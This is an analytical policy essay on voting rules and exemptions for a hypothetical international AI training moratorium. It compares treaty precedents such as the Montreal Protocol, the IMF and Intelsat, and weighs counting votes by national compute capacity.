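An exemption for one training run would end with the run, so a missing end date would do less harm than it would in an exemption for a whole class of runs. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets its council exempt categories such as medical technology, and a category that seems narrow when the council votes could cover much larger or more general systems a decade later. With an end date, the applicant would have to win another majority to keep the exemption, rather than opponents having to win one to end it.

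### Methyl bromide and a new decision each year

Unlike the farm waiver, the exemptions for methyl bromide had end dates. Farmers use this gas to kill soil pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops, but it damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical.

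Under criteria from 1997, a country that wanted a critical-use exemption had to show that a lack of methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption", that its farmers had no technically and economically feasible alternative, and that it was trying to find one. The government collected applications from farmers and sent the treaty's secretariat a request in tonnes. A committee of technical experts examined the request crop by crop and recommended an amount, and the parties then decided.

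The United States asked for about 39% of its 1991 consumption for the first year, 2005. The treaty had already brought developed countries down to 30%, so an exemption of that size from the final ban would have allowed American use to rise again. European governments objected, and a meeting in Nairobi in November 2003 ended without an agreement. The parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004, the first in the treaty's history. They settled the question by consensus, although they could have voted.

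The resulting decision gave eleven countries exemptions for a total of about 13,400 tonnes. The United States received 8,942 tonnes, two-thirds of the total and 35% of its 1991 consumption. It could produce or import only up to 30% of 1991 consumption and had to take the rest from existing stocks. The compromise let American farmers use more than before without any increase in new supply. A supplementary decision later in the year raised the American total for 2005 to about 37%.

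The exemptions then shrank as farmers switched to other chemicals and methods. The last US exemption, for 2016, was about 235 tonnes, less than 1% of the 1991 figure. The parties had not foreseen this schedule in 2004 and did not need to, because each request covered a particular year and the United States had to keep justifying its remaining uses with newer evidence about the alternatives.

A weakness in the arrangement emerged in 2006, when a federal appeals court in Washington held that the parties' decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency because it believed the agency's rules allowed more methyl bromide than the parties had agreed to. An AI developer might likewise ignore conditions in an exemption if its own country's law did not contain them. A council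 could address this by making an exemption take effect only after the applicant had written the conditions into a domestic licence.

This case is the closest of the four to a system for training exemptions, because countries repeatedly requested specific amounts and experts advised on each request. But the experts had an easier job, because they could compare methyl bromide with other treatments in field trials and estimate what a smaller harvest would cost. Experts assessing a training run would have no such trials, so their advice would settle much less of the argument.

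### Chemical weapons after the final deadline

Some states request an exception when they can no longer comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons, with a possible extension of up to five more. In 2006, the members extended the deadline for the United States and Russia to 29 April 2012, the last date the treaty permits. American officials were already warning that the United States would probably miss it. By late 2011, the United States had destroyed almost 90% of its declared stockpile and Russia about 60%, and Libya was also going to be late.

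The members could not lawfully grant another extension without amending the treaty, and a single vote against an amendment defeats it. Instead, the annual conference decided in December 2011 what would happen if the three countries missed the deadline. If an attempt at consensus fails, ordinary decisions of the conference need only two-thirds of the members present and voting, with one vote each. The 2011 decision passed by 101 votes to 1.

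Iran, which Iraq had attacked with chemical weapons in the 1980s, cast the vote against. It argued that a missed deadline was a breach of the treaty and should be treated as one. Its vote would have blocked an amendment, but the members used a decision instead, so the vote did not change the outcome. An AI moratorium could have the same loophole. If a treaty has a strict procedure for exemptions and an easier one for something with much the same effect, applicants will use the easier one. For example, the If Anyone Builds It draft sets a low threshold for changing the training limit.

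The 2011 decision left the original deadline in place, although people often call it an extension. It required the three countries to finish in the shortest time possible, submit detailed plans with a completion date, report regularly on their progress, and host visits to their destruction sites. Russia planned to finish in 2015 but finished in September 2017, more than five years after the deadline. The United States finished in July 2023, more than eleven years after it but slightly ahead of its own plan.

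The conditions seem to have worked reasonably well, but the interests here were unusually aligned. Everyone wanted the weapons gone, including their owners, and a refusal would not have destroyed them any sooner and might have led one of the owners to stop cooperating. The members were giving the United States and Russia more time to do something useful, whereas an applicant for a training exemption wants permission to do what the moratorium forbids.

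### Nuclear exports to India and the limits of holding out

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that export nuclear materials and technology, let its members sell reactors and fuel to India, a trade it had been created to prevent. Its founders formed the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. From 1992, its guidelines let members sell reactors and fuel to countries without recognised nuclear weapons only if those countries accepted international inspections at all their nuclear sites. India, which has nuclear weapons but has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would not accept that condition.

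The United States had agreed in 2005 to resume civilian nuclear trade with India, and it asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception. The group had 45 members and decided by consensus, so any member could block the exception. At a meeting in Vienna in August 2008, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland rejected the American draft. They wanted the exception to end if India tested another nuclear weapon, to exclude the most sensitive technology, used for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, and to be reviewed regularly.

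The members met again in early September. On 5 September the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated India's promise not to test, and the group approved the exception the next day, after heavy diplomatic pressure on the last holdouts. The text, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published as INFCIRC/734, allows exports to Indian civilian sites that the agency inspects. It refers to India's promises, including the one on testing. Members are to inform one another about the exports they approve and can call a meeting if circumstances require it. But the text has no clause ending trade if India tests a weapon, no complete ban on exports of sensitive technology and no end date.

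Because every member had a veto, the six countries could delay the decision by about two weeks and obtain a public statement from India and some softer versions of their conditions. That is probably more than they would have obtained under majority voting, but it is modest given that a veto is the strongest voting right a state can have. It suggests that a small country may find it hard to keep using a veto when a large one badly wants the result.

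India was not a member of the group and did not vote. The United States made the request. Other exporters such as France and Russia also stood to gain, because the exception applied to every supplier. A state could similarly ask for a training exemption that mainly benefited a partner outside the moratorium. If the treaty barred only the applicant from voting, other states with a commercial interest in the request could still vote for it.

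### Why training exemptions may go differently

In all four cases, small and middle-sized states had enough votes to refuse, and they used them to bargain over the terms. The applicants also had considerable freedom to act without permission. The United States was going to keep its farm quotas, the chemical weapons could not be destroyed by April 2012, and the guidelines on nuclear exports were not legally binding. When a refusal would change little, approving the request in return for reports is sensible.

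How far this applies to AI depends on enforcement. If the members of a moratorium could not detect or stop a large training run, an applicant could go ahead after a refusal, and the others might again settle for transparency. If they could monitor the large chip clusters, a refusal would prevent the run. Small states' approval would then be more valuable, and leading powers would have more reason to fear their votes.

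A mistaken exemption for AI training would also be harder to correct later. The members of the Montreal Protocol could approve a little less methyl bromide every year, and a bad decision in one year did limited damage. But once an AI model is finished, someone can copy it, steal it or use it to help build a better one. Annual reports would not undo this, so the conditions would have to apply before and during the training run. They could include inspections of the data centre, limits on access to the model and agreed results at which the developer must stop.

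The applicants also faced no powerful rival with a strong reason to refuse. The United States and Russia both needed more time to destroy their chemical weapons, so neither gained by opposing the other. China had doubts about the exception for India but did not block it. China might, however, see an American training exemption as a direct threat to its security, and it could try to win the votes of its allies and trading partners. Small states might then matter mostly because the two powers would be competing for their votes.

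These four cases also cannot show how often bodies with equal votes refuse a request. They are famous because leading powers obtained something controversial, and three of the requests came wholly or mainly from the United States when it had enormous influence. The GATT's members granted more than a hundred waivers before 1995, but a government that expects to lose may never ask, or may withdraw its request before a vote, leaving little record.

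Bodies that give each state one vote do sometimes refuse exceptions. The International Whaling Commission, in which each member has one vote, agreed on a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and Japan spent decades asking it to allow some hunting again. Any new catch limit needed a three-quarters majority. In September 2018 the commission rejected Japan's last proposal by 41 votes to 27. Australia and the European Union countries were among the opponents, so small states were not the only ones blocking Japan. Japan left the commission the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

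## Votes weighted by money or use: the IMF and Intelsat

A leading power can avoid Japan's position in the whaling commission by securing extra votes before it joins. The United States did this at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and at Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Votes at the IMF depend mostly on how much money members commit, and votes at Intelsat depended on how much members used the satellites. In both organisations, the United States could block the most important decisions but needed other governments' support to pass them. Members of a moratorium would not contribute capital or share a service, so the case for weighting their votes would be weaker. However, some of the limits on American power in these organisations could still be useful.

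### How the IMF turns quotas into votes

The IMF lends to countries that are short of foreign currency. Each of its 191 members has a quota, set in the IMF's unit of account, the special drawing right (SDR). One SDR is worth about $1.40. The quota sets the member's compulsory contribution, guides how much it can borrow and determines most of its votes. According to *What are quotas?*, a member pays up to a quarter of its quota in SDRs or major currencies and the rest in its own currency.

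A formula guides the size of the quotas. As the IMF explains, it combines four measures of a country's place in the world economy:

calculated quota share = (0.50Y + 0.30O + 0.15V + 0.05R)<sup>0.95</sup>

Y is the country's share of world GDP, measured 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at exchange rates that correct for lower prices in poorer countries. O, for openness, is its share of cross-border payments and receipts. V, for variability, measures how much its foreign income and capital flows fluctuate, which indicates how likely it is to need a loan. R is its share of currency and gold reserves. The exponent of 0.95 narrows the gaps between countries. It raises the share of a country at 0.01% by almost half relative to that of a country at 20%. The IMF then scales the results to add up to 100%.

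Actual quotas come from bargaining and can differ a lot from the formula's results. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who devised the first formula in the 1940s, later recalled that his superior, Harry Dexter White, had told him in advance roughly which quotas it should produce for the main allies. Negotiators choosing a measure for AI would probably also work out who gained from each option before discussing its merits.

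A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus basic votes, which are the same for everyone. Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. The quota accounts for 3,007 of these votes, so the other 1,452 are basic votes. The same calculation gives approximate figures for other members:

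| Member | Share of quotas | Votes from quota | Basic votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | 830,000 | 1,452 | 16.5% |
| China | 6.4% | 305,000 | 1,452 | 6.1% |
| Ethiopia | 0.06% | 3,007 | 1,452 | 0.09% |
| Marshall Islands | 0.001% | 50 | 1,452 | 0.03% |

Basic votes increase the Marshall Islands' share of the vote about thirtyfold, but the United States still has about 550 times as many votes. Basic votes make up only 5.5% of the total.

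Most IMF members vote through a director they share with other countries. The Executive Board, which has 25 directors, usually meets several times a week and approves the IMF's loans. In 2020, the United States, China, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Russia and Saudi Arabia each had their own director, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020). The other members form groups, and each group elects one director. In 2020, 46 African countries shared two directors. In October 2023, the members agreed to give sub-Saharan Africa a third director without changing any member's share of the votes, according to Trends MENA's *IMF agrees on rise in funding, extra Africa board seat*.

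A director has to cast all of a group's votes as a single block. Moldova, for example, belongs to a group that includes the Netherlands, Belgium and Ukraine. If the group's director supports a decision that Moldova opposes, Moldova's votes count in favour. Formal votes are rare because the board usually works by consensus, but the directors know how a vote would turn out. A small AI council could use similar groups to give every state some representation, but a country without a frontier developer might then share a group with an applicant.

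### Why Washington alone can block

The IMF approves loans and most other business by a simple majority of the weighted votes, but major decisions need 70% or 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. Changes in quotas need 85%. Amendments to the founding treaty need 85% and the support of three-fifths of the members, as the IMF explained when it proposed an amendment in 2008.

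If every country except the United States supported an amendment, they would have 83.5% of the votes, 1.5 points short of the 85% required. No other member can block an amendment alone, since Japan, the next largest, has about 6.1%. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14.1%, so they would need another country, such as Indonesia, to join them to block an amendment.

The American veto follows from the voting threshold, although the founding treaty does not mention it. Amendments needed 80% of the votes until 1978. When the American share was about to fall below 20%, the members raised the threshold to 85% to preserve the veto. The United States has since let its share shrink further to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, while keeping its veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial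 Institutions* (2026).

The choice of threshold could therefore matter as much to a moratorium as the choice of weights. If a treaty used the IMF's current shares and decided training exemptions the way the IMF decides loans, the United States could not approve or block one on its own. If it decided them the way the IMF decides amendments, the United States could block every Chinese request alone, while China would need many allies to block an American one.

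### Weights from an earlier world economy

China's share of world GDP rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, the Congressional Research Service reports. Its share of IMF votes is only about a third of the 2024 figure. Members must review quotas at least every five years, but a review can leave the shares unchanged, and any change needs American consent.

The last big adjustment took more than five years. In October 2010, finance ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, agreed in South Korea to double the quotas and shift votes towards emerging economies, according to the IMF's *Questions and Answers*. The IMF's Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, approved the reform that year. It raised total quotas from about SDR 238.5 billion to 477 billion and protected the voting power of the poorest members. But the US Congress did not approve the reform until December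 2015, and it took effect on 26 January 2016.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created, had opened in Beijing ten days earlier. China now has 26.4% of the votes there. The Congressional Research Service notes that many observers see China's dissatisfaction with its voting share in other institutions as one reason it created the bank. A country that considers its voting share unfair can weaken an organisation while remaining a member, by creating another one.

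The latest review is also waiting for Congress. In December 2023 the Board of Governors proposed raising all quotas by 50%, which would leave every member's share the same. The increase can take effect only if members with 85% of the quotas consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not, and the others cannot reach 85% without its 17.4%.

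Congress left the increase out of a spending bill in March 2026, as Lawder reported for Reuters. The IMF then moved the deadline to 15 November, having already extended it several times. In mid-October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration was still seeking Congress's approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The other governments had agreed to pay more into the IMF without asking the United States to give up any influence, and almost three years later they were still waiting for Congress to approve the increase.

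A real shift in the shares will take longer. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect the review due in 2028 to offer the first chance since 2010 for a significant change, and note that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role. Members disagree on whether the 2008 formula is still suitable. The IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (2026), which members adopted as a basis for the next talks, promise a new formula but tell negotiators to avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

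A lender can tolerate slow changes in voting weights because countries' shares of the world economy usually change gradually. If an AI treaty's weights were frozen for sixteen years, they would be based on figures from before most of today's frontier developers existed. The drafters could have the secretariat recalculate the weights every year under a fixed rule, so that updates wouldn't need approval from legislatures. Countries that expected to lose votes would probably resist such a rule.

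### Borrowers' complaints and creditors' fears

Developing countries have objected to the IMF's voting system for decades. *The Governance* (2024), a paper on the website of the G-24, a group of developing countries, criticises the imbalance between industrial and developing countries and blames it partly on the decline of basic votes. Each member originally had 250 basic votes. These made up about 11% of all votes in the 1940s but only about 2% before the 2008 reform, because quotas grew while basic votes stayed fixed. The IMF then set basic votes at a constant percentage of the total, so they now grow with quotas.

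A moratorium that combined basic votes with votes weighted by a fast-growing measure would need the same safeguard. If the number of basic votes were fixed, starting at 10% of the total, and the weighted votes doubled every year, the basic votes would fall to about 0.3% of the total within five years.

The paper also criticises the choice of variables. Even after later reforms, Belgium has 1.35% of the quotas and Indonesia 0.98%, although Indonesia has the larger economy and more than twenty times as many people. The openness variable favours small countries that trade heavily, like Belgium, and bargaining has preserved much of European countries' initial advantage.

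The complaint about votes concerns the terms of loans. A borrower usually has to accept conditions, such as cuts in public spending, and countries that rarely borrow have most of the votes on those conditions. Developing countries say this makes the terms too strict, as Forethought notes in its overview of voting rules. The Congressional Research Service cites several studies suggesting that American allies tend to receive more favourable terms than others.

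The defence of weighted votes is that a lender needs its creditors' trust. If borrowers had a majority, they could give themselves easy terms, and countries with money to lend would stop providing it, leaving poor countries with equal votes in an institution with little to lend. The IMF's 2026 principles contain a milder version of this argument, that a voice in the organisation brings responsibilities, including "effective support" for it.

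This is a good argument for giving creditors some protection, but the IMF's weights fit it only loosely. China has committed about $40 billion through its quota and another $63 billion in supplementary funds, which bring it no votes. Japan provides over 18% of one of the IMF's main reserve credit lines but has about 6% of the votes. If votes followed the money at risk, both countries would have more. The argument also does not justify giving one creditor a veto over every reform when several could share it.

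### Intelsat and the votes beyond the American share

Intelsat is closer to AI in one respect, since it dealt with a new technology in which the United States had a large lead. The American government could have set up a satellite system alone, but it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in world opinion, and it needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the votes worked.

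Intelsat members invested in the system and paid to use it, and their votes depended on their expected use. No satellites were operating yet, so the negotiators estimated use from telephone traffic. They counted international calls and also domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including these domestic calls in an apparently neutral measure favoured the leading power, the United States, because of its traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

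Forethought puts the United States' initial share of Intelsat votes at 60.1%. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. Forethought says this would leave the United States with at least 50.5%, but cutting 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%. The initial share was probably 61%, which would fall to 50.6%. In either case, the intention was to keep the United States above half so that the other members could never outvote it.

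The Europeans obtained a limit in return. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the United States also needed the support of at least one European government. On some of these matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with only its three non-European partners.

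In practice the members took most decisions unanimously. The voting rule may have encouraged compromise, or the Europeans may just have seldom thought it worthwhile to contest a decision. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that their technology was not good enough.

The interim agreements also required the United States to convene talks on a permanent settlement. These began in 1969, and two-thirds of the delegations could amend any text still in dispute. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% however much the country used the satellites. They also ended the management of the system by COMSAT, the American company that had run it from the start, after a transition period lasting until 1979.

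With 40%, the United States could still have blocked decisions that needed two-thirds of the weighted votes. But the agreement also allowed Intelsat's board to act if all but three of its governors agreed, whatever their shares. Even a country with a very large share therefore could not block a decision that nearly every other governor supported.

American influence at Intelsat fell much faster than at the IMF, largely because the first agreement was explicitly temporary. Washington accepted temporary terms so that Intelsat could start quickly. A moratorium could also start quickly under temporary terms that gave the leading powers a generous share of the votes for, say, five years. But the American lead in satellites mattered less each year as other countries learned to build them, and the United States had little to fear from losing some votes. If a training exemption gave one country a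 lasting advantage in AI, the decisions of the first five years might be the only ones that mattered.

### A proposal for an AI version of Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat as the model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The paper is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The project's founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

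Votes would follow equity in the project, in these proportions:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries that keep to the rules on training, members or not | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide them alone. It would then have all the voting power, meaning how often a member's vote changes the result, and the other members would have none. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release it for anyone to download, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, and New Zealand would count as much as the United States among the founders.

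The second condition, the founders' separate agreement, protects American allies if the United States gains two-thirds of the votes. If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67%, barely over two-thirds. But companies may buy equity without getting any votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the rule counted only voting equity, the United States would have 52 out of 77 points, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds by itself. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' separate agreement, so the allies' protection could disappear as companies invested.

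The project's purpose would be to build AI, but it would also rule on members' requests to train large models, which is similar to granting training exemptions. Members could train models above 1e27 FLOP only if the project approved and could check that the new model would not be able to automate much AI research. That threshold is a thousand times the limit in the If Anyone Builds It draft. These approvals are not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably be enough. The United States could then approve an American company's request and refuse a Canadian one without anyone else's vote.

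Forethought defends the 52% as feasible, arguing that the likely alternative is an American project that other countries do not control at all. It concedes that the small group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". China could join and buy equity but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse. Excluding China from the founders might work for a coalition that hopes to stay ahead of it. But a moratorium needs China to stop training as well, and it is hard to see why China would accept a limit that the United States could waive for itself.

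### If members pay nothing in

In its overview, Forethought wonders whether countries accept weighted voting only in organisations that lend money or rely on large contributions from members. The IMF and Intelsat are consistent with this, since in both, a country with more votes also paid more of the cost. This discouraged countries from claiming more votes than they were willing to pay for, and it compensated the others for having fewer.

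Members of a moratorium would mainly give up training runs. They might also pay for inspectors, and the treaty could weight votes by those payments. But inspections would probably cost much less than a large training exemption would be worth, so rich countries could buy control of the council cheaply. If the treaty weighted votes by compute capacity instead, countries would get voting weight for chips they already owned for other reasons, without having to contribute anything to the agreement.

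The creditors' argument may even count against weighting votes by computing power. At the IMF, the countries whose money is at risk have most of the votes on a borrower's request. A country applying for a training exemption resembles the borrower, because it asks the others to accept a risk for its benefit. By this reasoning, the other countries should decide on the request, and the size of their AI industries should have little effect on their share of the votes.

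In 1976 the United Kingdom, which had the IMF's second-largest quota and therefore a large share of the votes, asked the Fund for a loan of $3.9 billion. It had to accept deep cuts in public spending, largely because the United States and West Germany insisted on them. Its votes did not protect it, because other creditors together had more. Under a moratorium with votes weighted by compute, the country with the most votes might also be the most frequent applicant for exemptions.

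The limits on the largest member are easier to transfer than the weights, because they do not depend on what the weights measure. They can be tried on the earlier invented treaty with twenty members, in which the applicant has 70% of the compute capacity, its six partners have 12%, and the rival and the twelve other countries vote against. Suppose that votes follow compute. The IMF rows also set aside 5.5% of the total for basic votes, and the last row shares out the applicant's votes above 40% equally among the other members, as Intelsat's permanent agreement did:

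| Rule | In favour | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, as for a loan | 79% | More than 50% | Granted |
| IMF, as for an amendment | 79% | 85% | Refused |
| Intelsat, first 60 days | 82% | 82.5% | Refused |
| Intelsat, after 60 days | 82% | 78.5% | Granted |
| Intelsat from 1973, with a cap of 40% | 61% | 66.7% | Refused |

Intelsat's first rule delays the request by only 60 days, after which the partners' 12% is more than enough. A delay was a reasonable compromise over satellite launches because all the members wanted a working system. In a dispute over whether a training run is safe, the objections might be just as serious after two months, so a moratorium would do better to keep the higher requirement.

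A treaty could also require the extra votes to come from countries with no share in the benefits. The applicant's six partners expect access to the finished model, so their support is weak evidence that the run is safe. None of these rules would give the rival a veto. Even with the 85% threshold, its 14.5% of the votes would be just too few to block approval, and it would have to persuade two of the twelve other countries to join it.

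## Compute as the measure of a vote

If votes followed compute capacity, the members of a moratorium would have to agree on a figure for each country's AI chips. Recent estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about 15%, partly because researchers count different things. Under any of these estimates, the United States would have most of the votes, and the other members' influence would depend more on the share of votes needed for a decision than on their own chips.

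### What counts as a country's compute

If an American cloud company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, Malaysia could claim the votes for it because the chip is on its territory, the United States because the owner is American, and China because the user is Chinese. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, leaves questions of sovereignty aside but points out that even the technical part of an agreement has to specify a unit of compute and the types of chip to track.

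Location is the simplest basis, since inspectors can visit a building. The latest figures by location are in *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI. On 27 October 2026 the group estimated, mainly from customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, had estimated shares of about 75% and 15% for March 2025 from public information on several hundred large systems.

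At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A treaty could also credit chips to the home country of the company that operates the data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for compute. If American companies also ran 48% of the AI compute outside the United States and China, counting by operator would raise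 the American share from 72% to about 81%. A country that had built data centres for digital sovereignty might then have mostly added to American votes. The researchers could not identify any operator for projects with 36% of the investment, so it is unclear who would get those votes.

Counting use would tie votes most closely to actual AI development, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of their compute. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks only ownership, and use would be much harder to track. Rental contracts change constantly, and cloud companies would have to tell inspectors who their customers were. A government could ask its companies to rent as many foreign chips as possible during the month of the count.

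The last option is to count training already done, which would give countries votes for the activity that the moratorium restricts. Pilz and colleagues note that American companies trained 18 of the 25 largest models on record. Once the moratorium took effect, a country could lawfully add a very large run only with an exemption, so every exemption would give the applicant more votes on the next request.

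### Errors large enough to matter

Location is probably the most workable of these measures, but nobody knows exactly how many chips are in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval) through the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's.

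The estimate combines two methods. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege went missing or were diverted, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each probably handles. The two results overlap. Much of the range comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that the authorities and journalists detect, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

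On these figures, one percentage point of the world's compute is about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Adding the smuggled chips to those that Chinese companies own openly would therefore raise China's share from just over 5% to between 7% and 13%.

Ordinary mistakes can be just as large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 15 April the group removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, 5% of the world total, that it had counted by mistake. That was nearly as much computing power as it had credited to all Chinese companies. Two weeks later it added its estimate of smuggled chips to China's figure. Under weighted voting, each such correction, though good research practice, would shift votes between countries, and those that lost votes would have a reason to contest it.

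Official statistics do not settle the matter either. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

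Even with a complete and accurate list of chips, each country's share of the vote would depend on the unit used to measure compute. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the United States has just under five times China's compute in 16-bit operations per second, but almost eight times as much in H100-equivalents, which are based on the lowest precision each chip supports. Neither unit measures memory or the speed of connections between chips. Epoch AI cautions that H100-equivalents do not perfectly reflect practical performance, and in November 2026 it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). If votes depended on rated speed, a country could gain some cheaply with chips that had high rated speeds but were of little use for training.

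Counting chips to assign votes is in one respect easier than enforcing the ban. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, the commentary on the part of the draft treaty that moves AI chips into monitored facilities, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide. Intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to locate. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could train an illegal model in days but would account for only 0.05% of the votes. The count would be wrong enough to matter for voting only if it missed hundreds of thousands of chips, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding that many if governments let them in. They would have to do much of this work in person, because no chips yet report their own use reliably enough for a treaty to depend on, as *Hardware-Level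 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes about current proposals.

### Building chips to gain votes

Countries could also gain votes by building data centres, which is a more serious problem than measurement. A moratorium on training would probably allow new data centres, since companies would still need chips to run existing models. But the same chips would let a country train a forbidden model sooner if it left the agreement, so weighting votes by compute would reward members for becoming better able to break it.

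Adding compute would benefit a country most when it was near a voting threshold. The United States has 72% of compute and China has 10%. An exemption would need 85% of the votes, so China could not block one alone. If other countries' compute stayed the same, China would need about 60% more compute to pass 15% and gain a veto, while the United States would need about 2.2 times its present compute to approve exemptions by itself. Each might add compute partly to stop the other from reaching its threshold.

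Washington would have a further advantage, because American export controls restrict how many advanced chips other countries can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, now the leading source of AI compute in China, will make less than 4% as much compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The United States could therefore reduce a rival's future votes by refusing an export licence, or add to an ally's by granting one. A government has less control over another country's population or the size of its economy.

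Votes for declared chips could have the benefit of giving China some reason to reveal smuggled chips to inspectors. At present, the owners of such chips have every reason to hide them. At the median estimate, the smuggled chips would be worth about three percentage points of the vote. But a government that wanted a secret training project would presumably give up the votes and keep the chips hidden. The United States might also refuse to let chips smuggled in breach of its laws count against it in a vote.

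Arms inspectors normally look for weapons that a state has failed to declare. If votes were weighted by computing power, inspectors would also have to look for chips that a state had declared but did not have, or that no longer worked. A sensible rule would count only working chips at monitored sites. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, inspectors would be monitoring those sites anyway, so the extra work might be modest.

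### A frozen year or a cap

The members could remove the incentive to build more computing power by freezing the voting weights at some past date. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a similar argument about population. If votes in an international AI project were allocated by population, and advanced technology allowed very fast population growth, the country whose population grew fastest could take control. The note therefore favors fixed votes, though it acknowledges that they could become badly out of proportion over time.

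With chips, this would happen within a few years. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, the chips from the frozen year would make up 6% of it after three years and 1% after five. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, roughly as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025. Recalculating the weights every year would keep them current, but it would again reward building more computing power.

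Countries would also have reason to dispute the choice of year. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, China had about 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance at the start of 2019, 40% at the start of 2022 and 15% in March 2025. Under an 85% threshold, either of the earlier shares would give China a veto, and the latest would leave it just short. The dataset covers only 10–20% of all capacity, and the researchers say that the 2022 peak may be an artefact of this. Freezing the year would therefore base permanent votes on uncertain data that inspectors could no longer check by counting chips.

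A cap of 30% of the votes per member would work differently, because the United States would stop gaining votes from new data centres. Countries below the cap would still gain votes by adding compute, so the competition would move to them. The treaty would also need a rule for redistributing the 42 percentage points of the American share above the cap. Sharing them in proportion to the other members' compute would raise China from 10% to 25%, while sharing them equally among seven other members would raise it to 16%.

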